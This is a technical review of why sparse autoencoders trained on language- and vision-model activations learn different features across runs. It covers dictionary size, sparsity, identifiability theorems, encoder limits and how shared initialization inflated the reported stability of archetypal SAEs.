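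The two groups' ReLU SAEs differ in stability even when scored the same way. If 81% of the features on GPT-2 have a match above 0.7 in at least 95% of runs, the mean similarity between two runs must be at least 0.81 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.54, which is higher than the 0.47 that Song and colleagues found on Pythia.

Dead features are probably part of the reason. Song and colleagues average over all features, and many matched pairs in their ReLU SAEs had a similarity near zero, which they attribute to dead features. Only 0.3% of features in the ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 were unstable. A dead feature that stays near its random starting direction would count as unstable, so those SAEs must have had almost none. The JumpReLU results also fit this pattern. Song and colleagues found dead features in the JumpReLU SAEs on Pythia, which scored 0.49, and JumpReLU rose to second place on Gemma. But dead features may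 not account for the whole difference. If live features matched at 0.80 and dead ones at 0.15, half of the dictionary would have to be dead to produce a score of 0.47.

The comparisons also differ in sparsity and in the model. Song and colleagues chose the best setting for each type of SAE separately, which for TopK on Pythia was $k = 20$, the smallest they tried. Gerasimov and colleagues compared TopK and ReLU at nearly the same L0. The evidence for L1 comes from GPT-2, while the evidence for TopK comes from Pythia and Gemma. Computing both scores on the same SAEs, at a matched L0 and for live features only, would settle most of the disagreement. For now, the matched sparsity makes the case for L1 somewhat stronger on GPT-2, although L1 SAEs reconstruct activations less well.

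### Dictionary size, sparsity, layer and training length

Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlapped less between runs on Pythia 160M, and they suggest that SAEs diverge rather than converge as they grow. The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. These are the percentages of stable features in their TopK SAEs, with unstable features in brackets:

| Model and layer | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
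|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9 (21.9) | 35.6 (16.1) | 38.7 (8.8) |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7 (8.0) | 44.0 (6.6) | 43.2 (5.1) |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4 (3.1) | 47.0 (3.5) | 43.3 (4.0) |
| Pythia 160M, layer 4 | 42.1 (13.6) | 55.8 (10.9) | 63.4 (4.9) |
| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 51.3 (6.2) | 56.9 (9.6) | 31.6 (46.8) |
| Pythia 160M, layer 10 | 46.1 (6.4) | 52.7 (7.7) | 45.6 (11.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3 (4.2) | 64.7 (2.7) | 58.8 (2.1) |
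| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3 (1.3) | 54.8 (1.2) | 48.2 (2.4) |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1 (0.5) | 62.9 (0.8) | 50.9 (2.0) |

On Gemma, larger dictionaries have a smaller share of stable features at every layer, but at layer 4 of GPT-2 and Pythia they have a larger share. The worst result in the table is at layer 7 of Pythia, where nearly half of the features in the largest dictionary are unstable, although the dictionary half its size looks normal.

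One reason to expect a decline is that the number of active features stays fixed. In a dictionary four times as large, the average feature is active a quarter as often, so it gets a quarter as much training. Longer training could therefore remove some of the apparent effect of size.

The table also makes it unlikely that model size alone explains the low overlap on Llama 3 8B. Gemma 2 2B is far larger than GPT-2 or Pythia 160M, yet it has more stable features in most rows. The Llama SAE differed from the others in several ways, including its 131,000 features.

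Sparsity has a more consistent effect, at least for TopK. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62% to 50% and raised the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%. Paulo and Belrose also found that stability falls as $k$ rises, as did *Neighbor Crowding*. JumpReLU is much less sensitive, and its stable share fell only from 62% to 60% as L0 rose from 29 to 93. The sparsest setting is not always the most stable. Song and colleagues tried $k = 20$, 40 and 80 on Gemma and got their highest PW-MCC at 80.

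The collapse at $k = 256$ in *Neighbor Crowding* is an extreme case, because the activations have only 512 dimensions. After a billion tokens, 69% of the features were dead, compared with 1.4% at $k = 128$. Leaving out the dead features raised the stable share only from 3% to about 16%. A lower matching threshold, set from the similarity of random pairs, did not raise it much further. So most of the features in use at $k = 256$ differed between runs.

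The effect of the layer depends on the model. In the table, instability in GPT-2 falls clearly from layer 4 to layer 10. In Gemma, the unstable share also falls with depth, but the stable share is lowest in the middle. Paulo and Belrose found that overlap on Pythia was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower at the early layers and the last layer. On GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, SAEs trained on MLP outputs shared more features than those trained on the residual stream, but on Pythia they shared fewer.

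Gerasimov and colleagues also looked for each GPT-2 feature in an SAE trained on the next layer. Stable features were much more likely than unstable ones to have a close match there. Such comparisons can be misleading if the SAEs share their starting weights. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind interpretability team that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection for Gemma 2, started from the same weights. They warn that an earlier report of good matches between Gemma 2's layers probably depends on those shared starting weights.

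Longer training makes runs more alike, up to a point. In *Neighbor Crowding*, among the features that were clearly either stable or unstable, 15% were stable after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion. Gerasimov and colleagues continued to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first, to about 10% after one billion tokens, and then levelled off near 8%. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Short training can explain some low scores, but it is unlikely to explain the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found after training on 8 billion tokens.

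### How often unstable features are active

Rare features are less stable. Song and colleagues found that the average similarity between matched features was 0.51 for those active on fewer than about 2 tokens per million and 0.96 for those active on more than 26,700 per million. These two groups contain only 127 and 33 features. Across the three groups in between, which hold 99% of the features, the average rises less with frequency, from 0.74 to 0.84 to 0.89.

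Other results suggest that frequency is a poor guide to whether an individual feature is stable. *Neighbor Crowding* tests this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen stable feature ranks above a randomly chosen unstable one. A ranking no better than chance scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Ranking by frequency alone scored 0.61 on Pythia 70M and 0.49 on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose found that the most common features tended to have counterparts in all eight other runs and the rarest tended to have none, but many features without counterparts were more common than the average feature found in every run.

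These findings are compatible if very rare features are unstable and frequency matters little for the rest. Song and colleagues used 16,384 features with 20 active per token, so their average feature is active on 0.12% of tokens. In *Neighbor Crowding*, 64 of 8,192 features are active per token, or 0.78%, so fewer features are very rare. *Neighbor Crowding* also excluded features active fewer than 100 times in its 1.3 million test tokens, which removed many of the very rare features, for which frequency should matter most.

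On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. This difference need not conflict with the AUROC of 0.49 for the same model, because a few very common features can raise an average without much effect on a ranking. The two studies also used different layers and definitions.

### What unstable features respond to, and how much they matter

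Gerasimov and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open language model, explain what each feature responds to. Its explanations of unstable features typically describe spelling, such as words that start with "wr" or contain "cran", while those of stable features typically describe a phrase or its function, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appears in 39% of explanations for unstable features and 11% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones.

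Stable and unstable features show a similar difference in the tokens that activate them. Both groups include some features that respond to a few tokens and others that respond to many. Unstable features respond mostly to punctuation, formatting and fragments of words, while stable features respond to anything from single words and close synonyms to concepts that can be expressed in many ways.

GPT-5 could often tell stable features from unstable ones by their explanations alone. After seeing 100 labelled examples, it classified 88 of 100 new ones correctly, with equal numbers of stable and unstable features. The method would be less useful on a real dictionary, where stable features are much more common. The keyword analysis covered 6,547 stable features and 1,020 unstable ones. At this ratio, if GPT-5's error rate were the same for both groups, only about half of the features it called unstable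 would actually be unstable. Even the word "substring" occurs in more explanations of stable features (about 740) than of unstable ones (about 400).

Explanations of stable features were also more accurate. Qwen3-32B used each explanation to predict whether the feature was active in each of 14 new passages, and explanations of stable features were 4.5 times as likely to get a perfect score.

Unstable features also matter less to the reconstruction. When Gerasimov and colleagues masked stable features, explained variance fell substantially, but masking four times as many unstable features changed it only slightly. Next-token loss followed the same pattern. With the average frequencies above, four unstable features are active, in total, about 1.6 times as often as one stable feature, so the difference is not due to masking less activity.

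*Neighbor Crowding* supports this with a different method. It measures how much the squared error rises when a feature is set to zero, counting only the tokens on which it is active to remove the effect of frequency. Ranking features by this increase gives an AUROC of 0.80 for stability, far better than ranking them by frequency.

These are averages over ordinary text, so someone checking a model for safety might care more about an unstable feature for a rare kind of deception than about any stable one.

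### Interpretable features that only one run finds

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. Paulo and Belrose generated explanations for all features in two runs on Pythia 160M and tested each explanation on 100 passages where its feature was active and 100 where it was not. The average score was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Features found in more runs tended to score higher, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

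One feature, for example, responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. Its best partner in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 and apparently responds to single characters or short strings inside longer words. Another feature responds to definite articles and other common words in legal language, and its explanation scored 0.91. Its partner has a similarity of 0.27 and responds mainly to punctuation and short connecting words.

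Paulo and Belrose picked these pairs for a high score in one run and a low score in the other, so the pairs can't be used to estimate how common such features are. They do show that one run can miss features that people would find useful. If a researcher trains a single SAE and finds no feature for legal citations, another seed might have produced one.

If a feature from one SAE has no match in a second, the second SAE may still represent the concept by spreading the same information over several features, none of them close to the original direction.

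### The same test on a randomly initialized GPT-2

Features can be easy to explain without being stable, so the two properties may help answer different questions. The clearest evidence is the control experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply there, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that automated explanations could still get high detection scores. Heap and colleagues, who had found a similar problem with explanation scores, recommend routinely including randomized models as a baseline.

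Stability therefore distinguished the trained model from the random one, although explanations did not. The reason is less clear, since an SAE could in principle learn the same token features from a random network every time. There may be so many roughly equivalent sets of token features that each run produces a different one. The experiment also covers only one small model and does not show that every stable feature is part of the trained model's computation.

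### Predicting stability from a single run

Training many SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to identify them from a single SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues tried this with a linear classifier that takes a feature's decoder direction as input. It worked almost as well on a new seed as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of about 0.7. (F1 combines the share of flagged features that are unstable with the share of unstable features that the classifier flags.) However, the classifier only applies to models with the same number of dimensions, and training it requires labels from many runs.

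*Neighbor Crowding* instead uses six numbers that do not depend on the model's width. They are the feature's frequency, its average strength when active, its contribution to reconstruction, the length and bias of its encoder, and its "crowding". Crowding is the average cosine similarity between the feature's decoder direction and those of its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. At $k = 64$ on Pythia 70M, a classifier using all six had an AUROC of 0.87. Crowding alone reached 0.82, the highest of any single number.

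Crowded features were more stable than isolated ones. The authors had expected the opposite, reasoning that every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could find different directions in a crowded region. One explanation they offer is that dense regions hold important concepts that every run represents with several features, while isolated features more often arise by chance from the starting weights.

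Crowding and the stability label both come from decoder similarity, so crowded features might have matched more often only because they had more chances to. To test this, the study randomly rotated the other run's dictionary, which preserves its shape but destroys any correspondence between individual features. After the rotation, crowding predicted the closest matches no better than chance. On real text, the strengths of matched features had a median correlation of 0.90, while a feature and its second-best match were almost uncorrelated. Agreement was highest for the most crowded features, so their matches were usually genuine.

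The classifier trained on Pythia 70M also worked on larger Pythia models. On Pythia 410M, its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2, it scored 0.41 at first, worse than guessing, because the contribution to reconstruction varied 142 times as much there and dominated the prediction. Rescaling the six numbers to GPT-2's own averages and spreads raised the score to 0.77 without requiring stability labels.

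The classifier transferred less well between stages of training. When fitted after 50 million tokens, it had an AUROC of only 0.70 on the same model after a billion. These scores also leave out every feature that matched in one of the other two runs but not both. Such features are probably the hardest to classify, so the method is likely to make more mistakes on a whole dictionary than the AUROC suggests.

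## Why training runs disagree

Two runs can end with different features because more than one dictionary fits the activations equally well, or because there is a single best dictionary and training fails to reach it. The theory of sparse dictionary learning, which is older than SAEs, covers the first possibility. In that theory, a dictionary is identifiable if the data and the sparsity limit rule out every alternative except those that only reorder or rescale its features.

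### When the data allow only one dictionary

Suppose that no activation uses more than $k$ features. The spark condition, as Song and colleagues state it, says that two different sets of strengths never produce the same activation. For a dictionary matrix $D$,

$$Df = Df' \;\Rightarrow\; f = f' \quad \text{whenever } f \text{ and } f' \text{ have at most } k \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, and the condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than $2k$. A dictionary containing all three directions from the absorption example ($u$, $v$ and $(u+v)/\sqrt{2}$) would fail the condition at $k = 2$, because the first two features together and the third alone can both produce the activation for "lion".

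In $d$ dimensions, any $d + 1$ directions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only if $2k \le d$. Random directions satisfy it whenever $2k \le d$. Most SAEs are far below this limit, but the SAEs in *Neighbor Crowding* with 256 active features in 512 dimensions, which had almost no stable features, are exactly at it.

Song and colleagues combine the spark condition with a uniqueness theorem by Hillar and Sommer. For a dictionary of $F$ features, there is a set of

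$$n = k \binom{F}{k}^2$$

sparse strength vectors that settles the matter. If two dictionaries satisfy the spark condition and both reproduce the resulting activations exactly, with at most $k$ active features each time, they are the same up to order and scale.

A counting argument explains the size of $n$. There are $\binom{F}{k}$ possible sets of $k$ active features. Suppose $k\binom{F}{k}$ activations are generated from one of these sets. A rival dictionary has to explain each activation with one of its own $\binom{F}{k}$ sets, so at least one rival set must explain $k$ or more of them. If the feature strengths vary enough, those $k$ activations determine a $k$-dimensional subspace, which both dictionaries must span with $k$ features. When two sets share exactly one feature, their subspaces meet in a line along that feature's direction.

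The sufficient number of data points, $n$, grows very quickly. In the toy experiment of Song and colleagues, 16 features with three active give 560 possible sets and an $n$ of 940,800, but they used only 50,000 data points. For their SAE on Pythia 160M, with 16,384 features and 20 active, $n$ is about $10^{133}$, compared with 500 million training tokens. This much data is sufficient but not necessary, and a TopK SAE did recover the toy dictionary almost completely. The theorem shows that sparsity can determine a dictionary with more features than dimensions, but it doesn't guarantee this in either experiment.

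It also requires exact reconstruction, while the main GPT-2 SAEs in the study by Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove a version that allows for error. They replace the spark condition with a requirement that the dictionary roughly preserves length:

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz \rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z \rVert^2.$$

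This has to hold for every $z$ whose non-zero entries belong to the features active on one or both of two typical activations. Otherwise, a modest error can hide a swap between similar features. If two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, swapping one for the other at strength 1 changes the reconstruction by a squared length of only 0.1. When $\delta$ is small, no swap at that strength changes the reconstruction so little. Two SAEs with a small error on almost every activation must then have nearly the same features and strengths, and the difference shrinks to zero as the error does.

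The proof also needs data varied enough that, for every feature, some pairs of activations share only that feature, as in the step with the intersecting subspaces. This condition fails in language whenever one concept implies another. For example, every token that activates "lion" also starts with L, so "lion" is never the only feature that two tokens share. The theorem therefore does not cover the kind of data that leads to absorption.

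A second assumption turned out to be too weak. After the conference accepted the paper, Nelson and colleagues rewrote the proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They had assumed a varied batch of activations with the same active features in the first SAE, but the proof works only if the batch also shares its active features in the second SAE. Their corrected version assumes that, for each set of active features, the strengths spread over a region of $k$-dimensional space rather than lying in a thin slice of it.

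### Too many features, or too few

Song and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data, where they could vary the size of the dictionary relative to the number of true features. These are their results for TopK SAEs with the correct $k$:

| True features | Learned features | Mean similarity to true features | Mean similarity between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 | 0.97 | about the same |
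| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first setting, a standard ReLU SAE scored only 0.63, close to chance. The limit on active features may not be the only reason TopK did so much better. Song and colleagues drew the strengths from a normal distribution, so half of them were negative, and a ReLU SAE cannot give a feature a negative strength. It would need 32 directions to represent 16 features of either sign, but it had only 16. The TopK encoder in their proof keeps negative values. If the encoder in the experiment did too, it had an advantage unrelated to sparsity.

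Nelson and colleagues isolated this effect on artificial data with 4,096 true features in 768 dimensions, where strengths could be positive or negative. Two ordinary TopK runs had a mean similarity of 0.61, compared with 0.94 for two runs of a version that allows negative strengths. Most of this difference could be because the ordinary runs had too few features. If each learned a random half of the 8,192 signed directions (two for each true feature), the expected score would be about 0.67. On Pythia 160M, the gap was much smaller (0.81 compared with 0.87).

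Spare features cause another kind of disagreement, because each run may use them differently. In a similar experiment with 40 true features, Song and colleagues ranked the learned features by their similarity to the true ones and found that similarity stayed high well past the 40th. Several learned features therefore matched the same true feature well, and small differences between runs decided which matched best. Song and colleagues call this selection ambiguity.

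The 80 learned features that best matched the true ones were compared with the 80 that best matched another run. If the two selections were unrelated, about half of the features in one would also be in the other. The overlap rose during training, but the runs never agreed perfectly.

When the dictionary was too small, most of the learned directions were probably blends of several true features. If each run had instead learned a different subset of the true features, each of the 80 learned features would be a copy of a true one, and the similarity to the truth in the last row of the table would be close to 1, not 0.75. In a version of the experiment with 20-dimensional activations, the two scores were 0.74 and 0.62. By a rough calculation, chance alone would give about 0.67 for the first, because each learned direction has 800 candidates, and just over 0.5 for the second.

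True features also differ in how common they are. Song and colleagues divided the 800 true features into ten equal clusters with frequencies proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and drew all the active features of each data point from one cluster. The number of learned features that matched a cluster was roughly proportional to the cluster's frequency to the power of 1.4. The most common cluster was ten times as frequent as the rarest, so it matched about 25 times as many learned features: 38 of the 80, compared with one or two for the rarest.

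They argue that rare features are less stable because an SAE can have more features than it needs for common concepts and too few for rare ones. In this experiment, though, even the most common cluster had only 38 learned features for 80 true ones, so every cluster had too few. In a larger simulation with 1,000 learned features and a long tail of rare clusters, features that were active more often matched better between runs. But frequency predicted stability poorly in the real SAEs of *Neighbor Crowding*, so capacity is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

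There is some direct evidence from a real model that small dictionaries miss information. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares GPT-2 dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had no counterpart with a similarity above 0.7 in the smaller one, including a feature that responds to "make sure". Adding these features to the smaller SAE one at a time reduced its error in 628 cases. The other 879 features had a counterpart, and adding one of them usually increased the error because the smaller SAE already covered that information. The same test on two runs of equal size would show whether an unmatched feature captures information that the other run missed or only represents the same information differently.

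### Features that share a small subspace

Sparsity normally rules out rotated dictionaries, but it works less well when a group of features lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Suppose 20 features lie in one plane. Any three of them are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 3 and the spark condition fails for any $k$ of 2 or more. When two features are active, their sum is a point in the plane, and infinitely many other pairs of directions could produce the same point.

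Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features arise in this way. In their GPT-2 dictionaries, the unstable features lie in much the same subspace in every run. They effectively use 59–65% of the 768 dimensions, compared with 80–81% for equally large samples of stable features. Different runs might therefore find much the same subspace but divide it into features differently.

However, 59% of 768 is about 450 dimensions, which is far too many for the features to rotate freely. About 1,600 features were unstable, each active on 0.18% of tokens on average, so a typical token has only about three of them active. Three features cannot rebuild an arbitrary vector in 450 dimensions, so rotating the whole subspace would normally reduce accuracy or sparsity. The explanation can still work if the unstable features form many small groups, each with a few dimensions of its own. The overlap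 measure cannot detect such groups because it pools all the unstable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrestricted random directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features, so about half the activations contained two or more from the plane. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features almost perfectly, and these features reappeared in nearly every run. Features from the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, although the subspaces that the runs learned for them were more alike than expected by chance. The same difference appeared with other values of $k$ and with shared subspaces of other sizes.

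Rotation within the plane would not by itself produce a figure as low as 25%, at least with the usual threshold of 0.7. Twenty directions in a plane are 18 degrees apart on average, and at that threshold two directions match if they are within 46 degrees of each other. Almost every direction in one run would therefore have a match in the other, however the directions were rotated. Presumably many of the learned features pointed partly out of the plane or were hardly used. The test shows that SAEs have trouble with features that share a plane, but not that rotation is the reason.

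The data contained enough information to recover the unstable features more accurately than the SAE did. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contributions of the stable features, and clustered the remainders. The cluster centres were substantially closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were, though the method relied on knowing how many features to look for. When they used the centres as fixed decoder directions and retrained the encoder, explained variance did not improve.

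They present the shared subspace as one mechanism that can produce unstable features, and do not claim that it accounts for all of them.

### Concepts that fill a curve or a surface

A language model may represent some concepts without using separate directions. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, collected activations of Llama 3.1 8B for ages, temperatures, colours and days of the week. After PCA, the activations for each concept formed a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the model's predictions changed smoothly.

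An SAE can cover such a shape in two ways. A small group of features can span the subspace containing the whole shape, so that all of them are active at every point and only their strengths change. Or each feature can be active on one stretch of the shape, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They find that real SAEs mix the two, often with many redundant features active at the same point, and call this dilution.

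Both ways of representing a shape allow more than one set of features. For the first, Bhalla and colleagues prove a recovery theorem. Suppose a shape lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace spanned by $k$ of the dictionary's features, and every pair of features in the dictionary has an absolute cosine below $1/(2k-1)$. If the error is small, an ideal sparse decoder will then represent the shape with those $k$ features. For a plane, the cosine must be below 1/3. Many pairs of directions in the plane meet this condition, and the theorem applies equally to all of them. With tiling, the SAE can shift all the tiles along the curve and cover it equally well. Bhalla and colleagues therefore argue that runs with different starting weights may find different but equally valid decompositions.

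A single circle is unlikely to cause many failed matches, though. Suppose one run covers a circle with eight evenly spaced directions and another run uses the same eight, shifted by half a step. The nearest directions are 22.5 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.92, so they count as matches. Even with four directions, the cosine is 0.71. Features fall below the threshold only if the shape has more dimensions or the SAE covers it with very few features. Smaller shifts could still matter to someone labelling features, since two matched features may respond to different ranges of temperature.

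The choice of features is narrower when a concept's values cluster at a few points. In a discussion under *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, a co-author reports that a single weekday feature in the 768-feature dictionary splits into features for individual days in the 49,152-feature dictionary. No day falls between Monday and Tuesday, so it makes sense to have a feature for each, whereas temperature has no such natural divisions.

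Curved concepts may also violate the corrected assumption in the near-uniqueness theorem. That assumption can fail if an SAE uses $k$ active features on activations that vary in fewer than $k$ independent ways. Dilution, in which several redundant features describe one position on a curve, seems very similar to this case, although Nelson and colleagues regard the case as pathological.

### What the encoder cannot recover

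Even if the data determine the dictionary, an SAE must also compute the strengths in a single pass. Song and colleagues argue that TopK training leads to the spark condition automatically. Their proof assumes that the encoder can recover any $k$-sparse set of strengths $f$ from the activation $Df$. If the spark condition failed, two different $k$-sparse sets of strengths would give the same activation, and the encoder could not recover both because it returns only one answer per activation.

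The proof is logically valid, but a standard encoder cannot satisfy its assumption. The encoder reads a feature's strength correctly, whatever else is active, only if the feature's encoder direction has a dot product of 1 with its own decoder direction and 0 with all the others. This is possible for at most as many features as there are dimensions, and SAEs have many more, so some features must interfere with the readings of others. An encoder can be nearly right on typical data, but the proof assumes that it is exactly right on every possible combination of features.

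A reader commenting on *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* points out that an SAE's training loss includes the encoder's mistakes, so the dictionary that minimises this loss may differ from the one that best describes the data.

Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still use it differently. Nelson and colleagues prove this by constructing a dictionary with four directions in one plane, (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.4, 1.4) is the sum of the first two with strength 1.4 each, or of the last two with strength 1 each. One run could always use the first pair and another run the second, so people who label features by when they are active would label them differently. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that SAEs usually learn them. On Pythia 160M, though, two TopK runs had a mean decoder similarity of 0.81, while the sets of features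 active on a token overlapped by only 40% after matching (features active in both runs, divided by features active in either).

Nelson and colleagues tested whether the encoder was responsible by recomputing the strengths with orthogonal matching pursuit, a slower method that adds one feature at a time and recalculates all the strengths after each addition. On artificial data, with SAEs that allow negative strengths, the overlap rose from 49% to 91%, so the dictionaries were good enough and the encoder was the problem. But on Pythia, the same change lowered the overlap from 63% to 40%.

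An encoder that refines its estimate over five steps also gave mixed results. Runs became almost identical on the simpler artificial data. On Pythia, the new encoder reduced the reconstruction error, but the mean similarity between dictionaries fell from 0.86 to 0.80. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining disagreement arises largely because optimisation stops at different imperfect solutions in different runs. They have not tested this directly, but their results make it unlikely that a weak encoder is the main cause in language models.

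### Is there one set of features to find?

Paulo and Belrose view SAE features as one useful description among several. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. A canonical set would be unique, complete and made of features that cannot be broken down further. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, the paper's evidence includes that researchers can merge features across dictionaries of different sizes.

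Song and colleagues accept that some features of a real model will differ between runs, but they object to treating instability as inevitable. They also argue that a description chosen for its usefulness is more useful if it is stable, because researchers can't easily check a circuit built from features that change with the seed.

The explanation for much of the disagreement depends on whether activations are sums of separate, sparse directions. If they are, and the data are varied enough, there is a correct set of directions to find, and runs differ because of limited capacity, a weak encoder or incomplete optimisation. Better training should then bring the similarity between runs close to 1. Nelson and colleagues take this view of circuits, saying that if a model has one true mechanism, two SAEs that find different mechanisms cannot both be correct. But if a concept occupies a plane or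 a curved surface, two dictionaries can divide it differently and both describe it accurately.

The uniqueness theorems don't establish which of these views is right, because they assume that sparse combinations of features reproduce the activations almost exactly. The experiments on language models are consistent with both. Most features in the better SAEs reappear across runs, which would be surprising if the choice of directions were entirely arbitrary. But the share of unstable features on GPT-2 levelled off with longer training, so more training of the same kind seems unlikely to make the rest stable.

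The reason two runs disagree may well differ from one feature to another. Researchers could test this by taking small groups of unmatched features that tend to be active on the same tokens, and checking whether each group spans the same few dimensions as some group in the other run. If it does, the two groups are probably different descriptions of the same thing; otherwise, at least one run has probably missed something.

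## How a stability score can be high for the wrong reason

Two runs may get a high stability score because the data led both to the same dictionary. They may also get one because they started from the same dictionary, because the score treats unrelated directions as similar, or because the training objective rewards the same mistake in both. The score alone is not enough to tell which of these reasons applies.

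### Archetypal SAEs

The best-documented example comes from vision models. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found that ordinary SAEs were unstable there, and suspected that the dictionary had too much freedom. An ordinary SAE can place its directions anywhere, even far from every activation in the data. In their alternative, the archetypal SAE, each direction is a weighted average of real data points. Averaging over all the activations would take too much computation, so they first ran k-means clustering and kept 32,000 cluster centres, or centroids. With directions written as rows, the dictionary is

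$$D = WC + \Lambda.$$

The rows of $C$ are the centroids. Each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that sum to 1, and each row of $\Lambda$ is a correction of length at most $\delta$. Training adjusts $W$ and $\Lambda$ while $C$ stays fixed.

Suppose the centroids are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (4, 4). Weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the direction (2, 2), and every set of weights gives a point in the triangle between the centroids. With the correction, a direction can lie up to $\delta$ outside the triangle.

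Fel and colleagues report a stability of 0.927 for archetypal SAEs with the correction and 0.542 for TopK SAEs on DINOv2, an image model from Meta. Both figures are mean cosine similarities after one-to-one matching, for dictionaries of 2,000 features. The archetypal SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well, with an explained variance of 0.893 compared with 0.895 for the TopK SAEs.

They also prove a stability bound for the version without the correction. If the data matrices $A$ and $A'$ of two runs differ by at most $\varepsilon$, then

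$$\lVert D - D' \rVert_F \le \sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon + 2\sqrt{k}\,\min(\lVert A \rVert_F, \lVert A' \rVert_F),$$

where $k$ is the number of features and $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. When the data are identical, the first term is zero but the second is not, so the bound still allows the dictionaries to be far apart. In that case it is no stronger than what follows from length alone, since a weighted average can't be longer than the longest data point. The bound therefore does not explain the score of 0.927.

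### Identical dictionaries before training

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, attribute the score to how the runs start. In the code that Fel and colleagues published, $W$ starts as the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ starts at zero, so each direction starts as the corresponding centroid. K-means returns the same centroids when the data and seed are the same. Two archetypal runs therefore had identical dictionaries, and a stability of 1, before any training. Their encoders started from different random weights, but these can affect the dictionary only through training. The TopK runs in the comparison did not start with identical dictionaries.

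Fel and colleagues mention a similar trend when they perturbed 5% or 10% of the dataset. These perturbations would shift the centroids, but probably not enough to give the runs independent starting points.

To separate the constraint from the starting point, Brzozowski and Chung used the example notebook that Fel and colleagues had released, which trains on DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. They repeated the experiment on layer 6 of Pythia 160M. Distance in this table is one minus the mean similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower is more stable:

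| SAE | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, constraint switched off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK, started from the shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are equal because they describe the same model. Switching off the constraint and the limit on the correction leaves a TopK SAE that starts from the centroids.

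Without any archetypal constraint, that SAE has a similarity of 0.932 on DINOv2, about the same as the 0.927 that Fel and colleagues reported. Adding the constraint more than triples the distance. On Pythia, the archetypal runs began with identical dictionaries and ended 0.170 apart, only slightly closer than TopK runs that began with unrelated dictionaries.

### Stability and stabilization

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, which is agreement at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs with different starting points move towards the same dictionary. Only stabilization is evidence that the data constrain the dictionary.

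A plot of the distance between runs throughout training shows whether they became similar or started that way. If the runs stabilize, the distance starts near the level for unrelated dictionaries and falls. If the distance is zero at the first step, the experiment has not tested stabilization. Song and colleagues also plotted consistency over the course of training, though not for this purpose.

Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 features on 50 million tokens at layer 6 of Pythia 160M and measured the nearest-neighbour distance every 100 steps. The distance stayed at zero for archetypal runs with the shared start. When they gave each archetypal run its own random weights and corrections but kept the centroids the same, the distance started at about 0.88 and ended at about 0.35. For TopK runs from random starts, it ended at about 0.17.

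The archetypal runs stabilized, but less than the plain TopK runs. Brzozowski and Chung say they stabilized at roughly half the rate, which seems to overstate the difference. Unrelated dictionaries of this size should start about 0.86 apart, so the distance fell by about 0.69 for the TopK SAEs and 0.53 for the archetypal SAEs.

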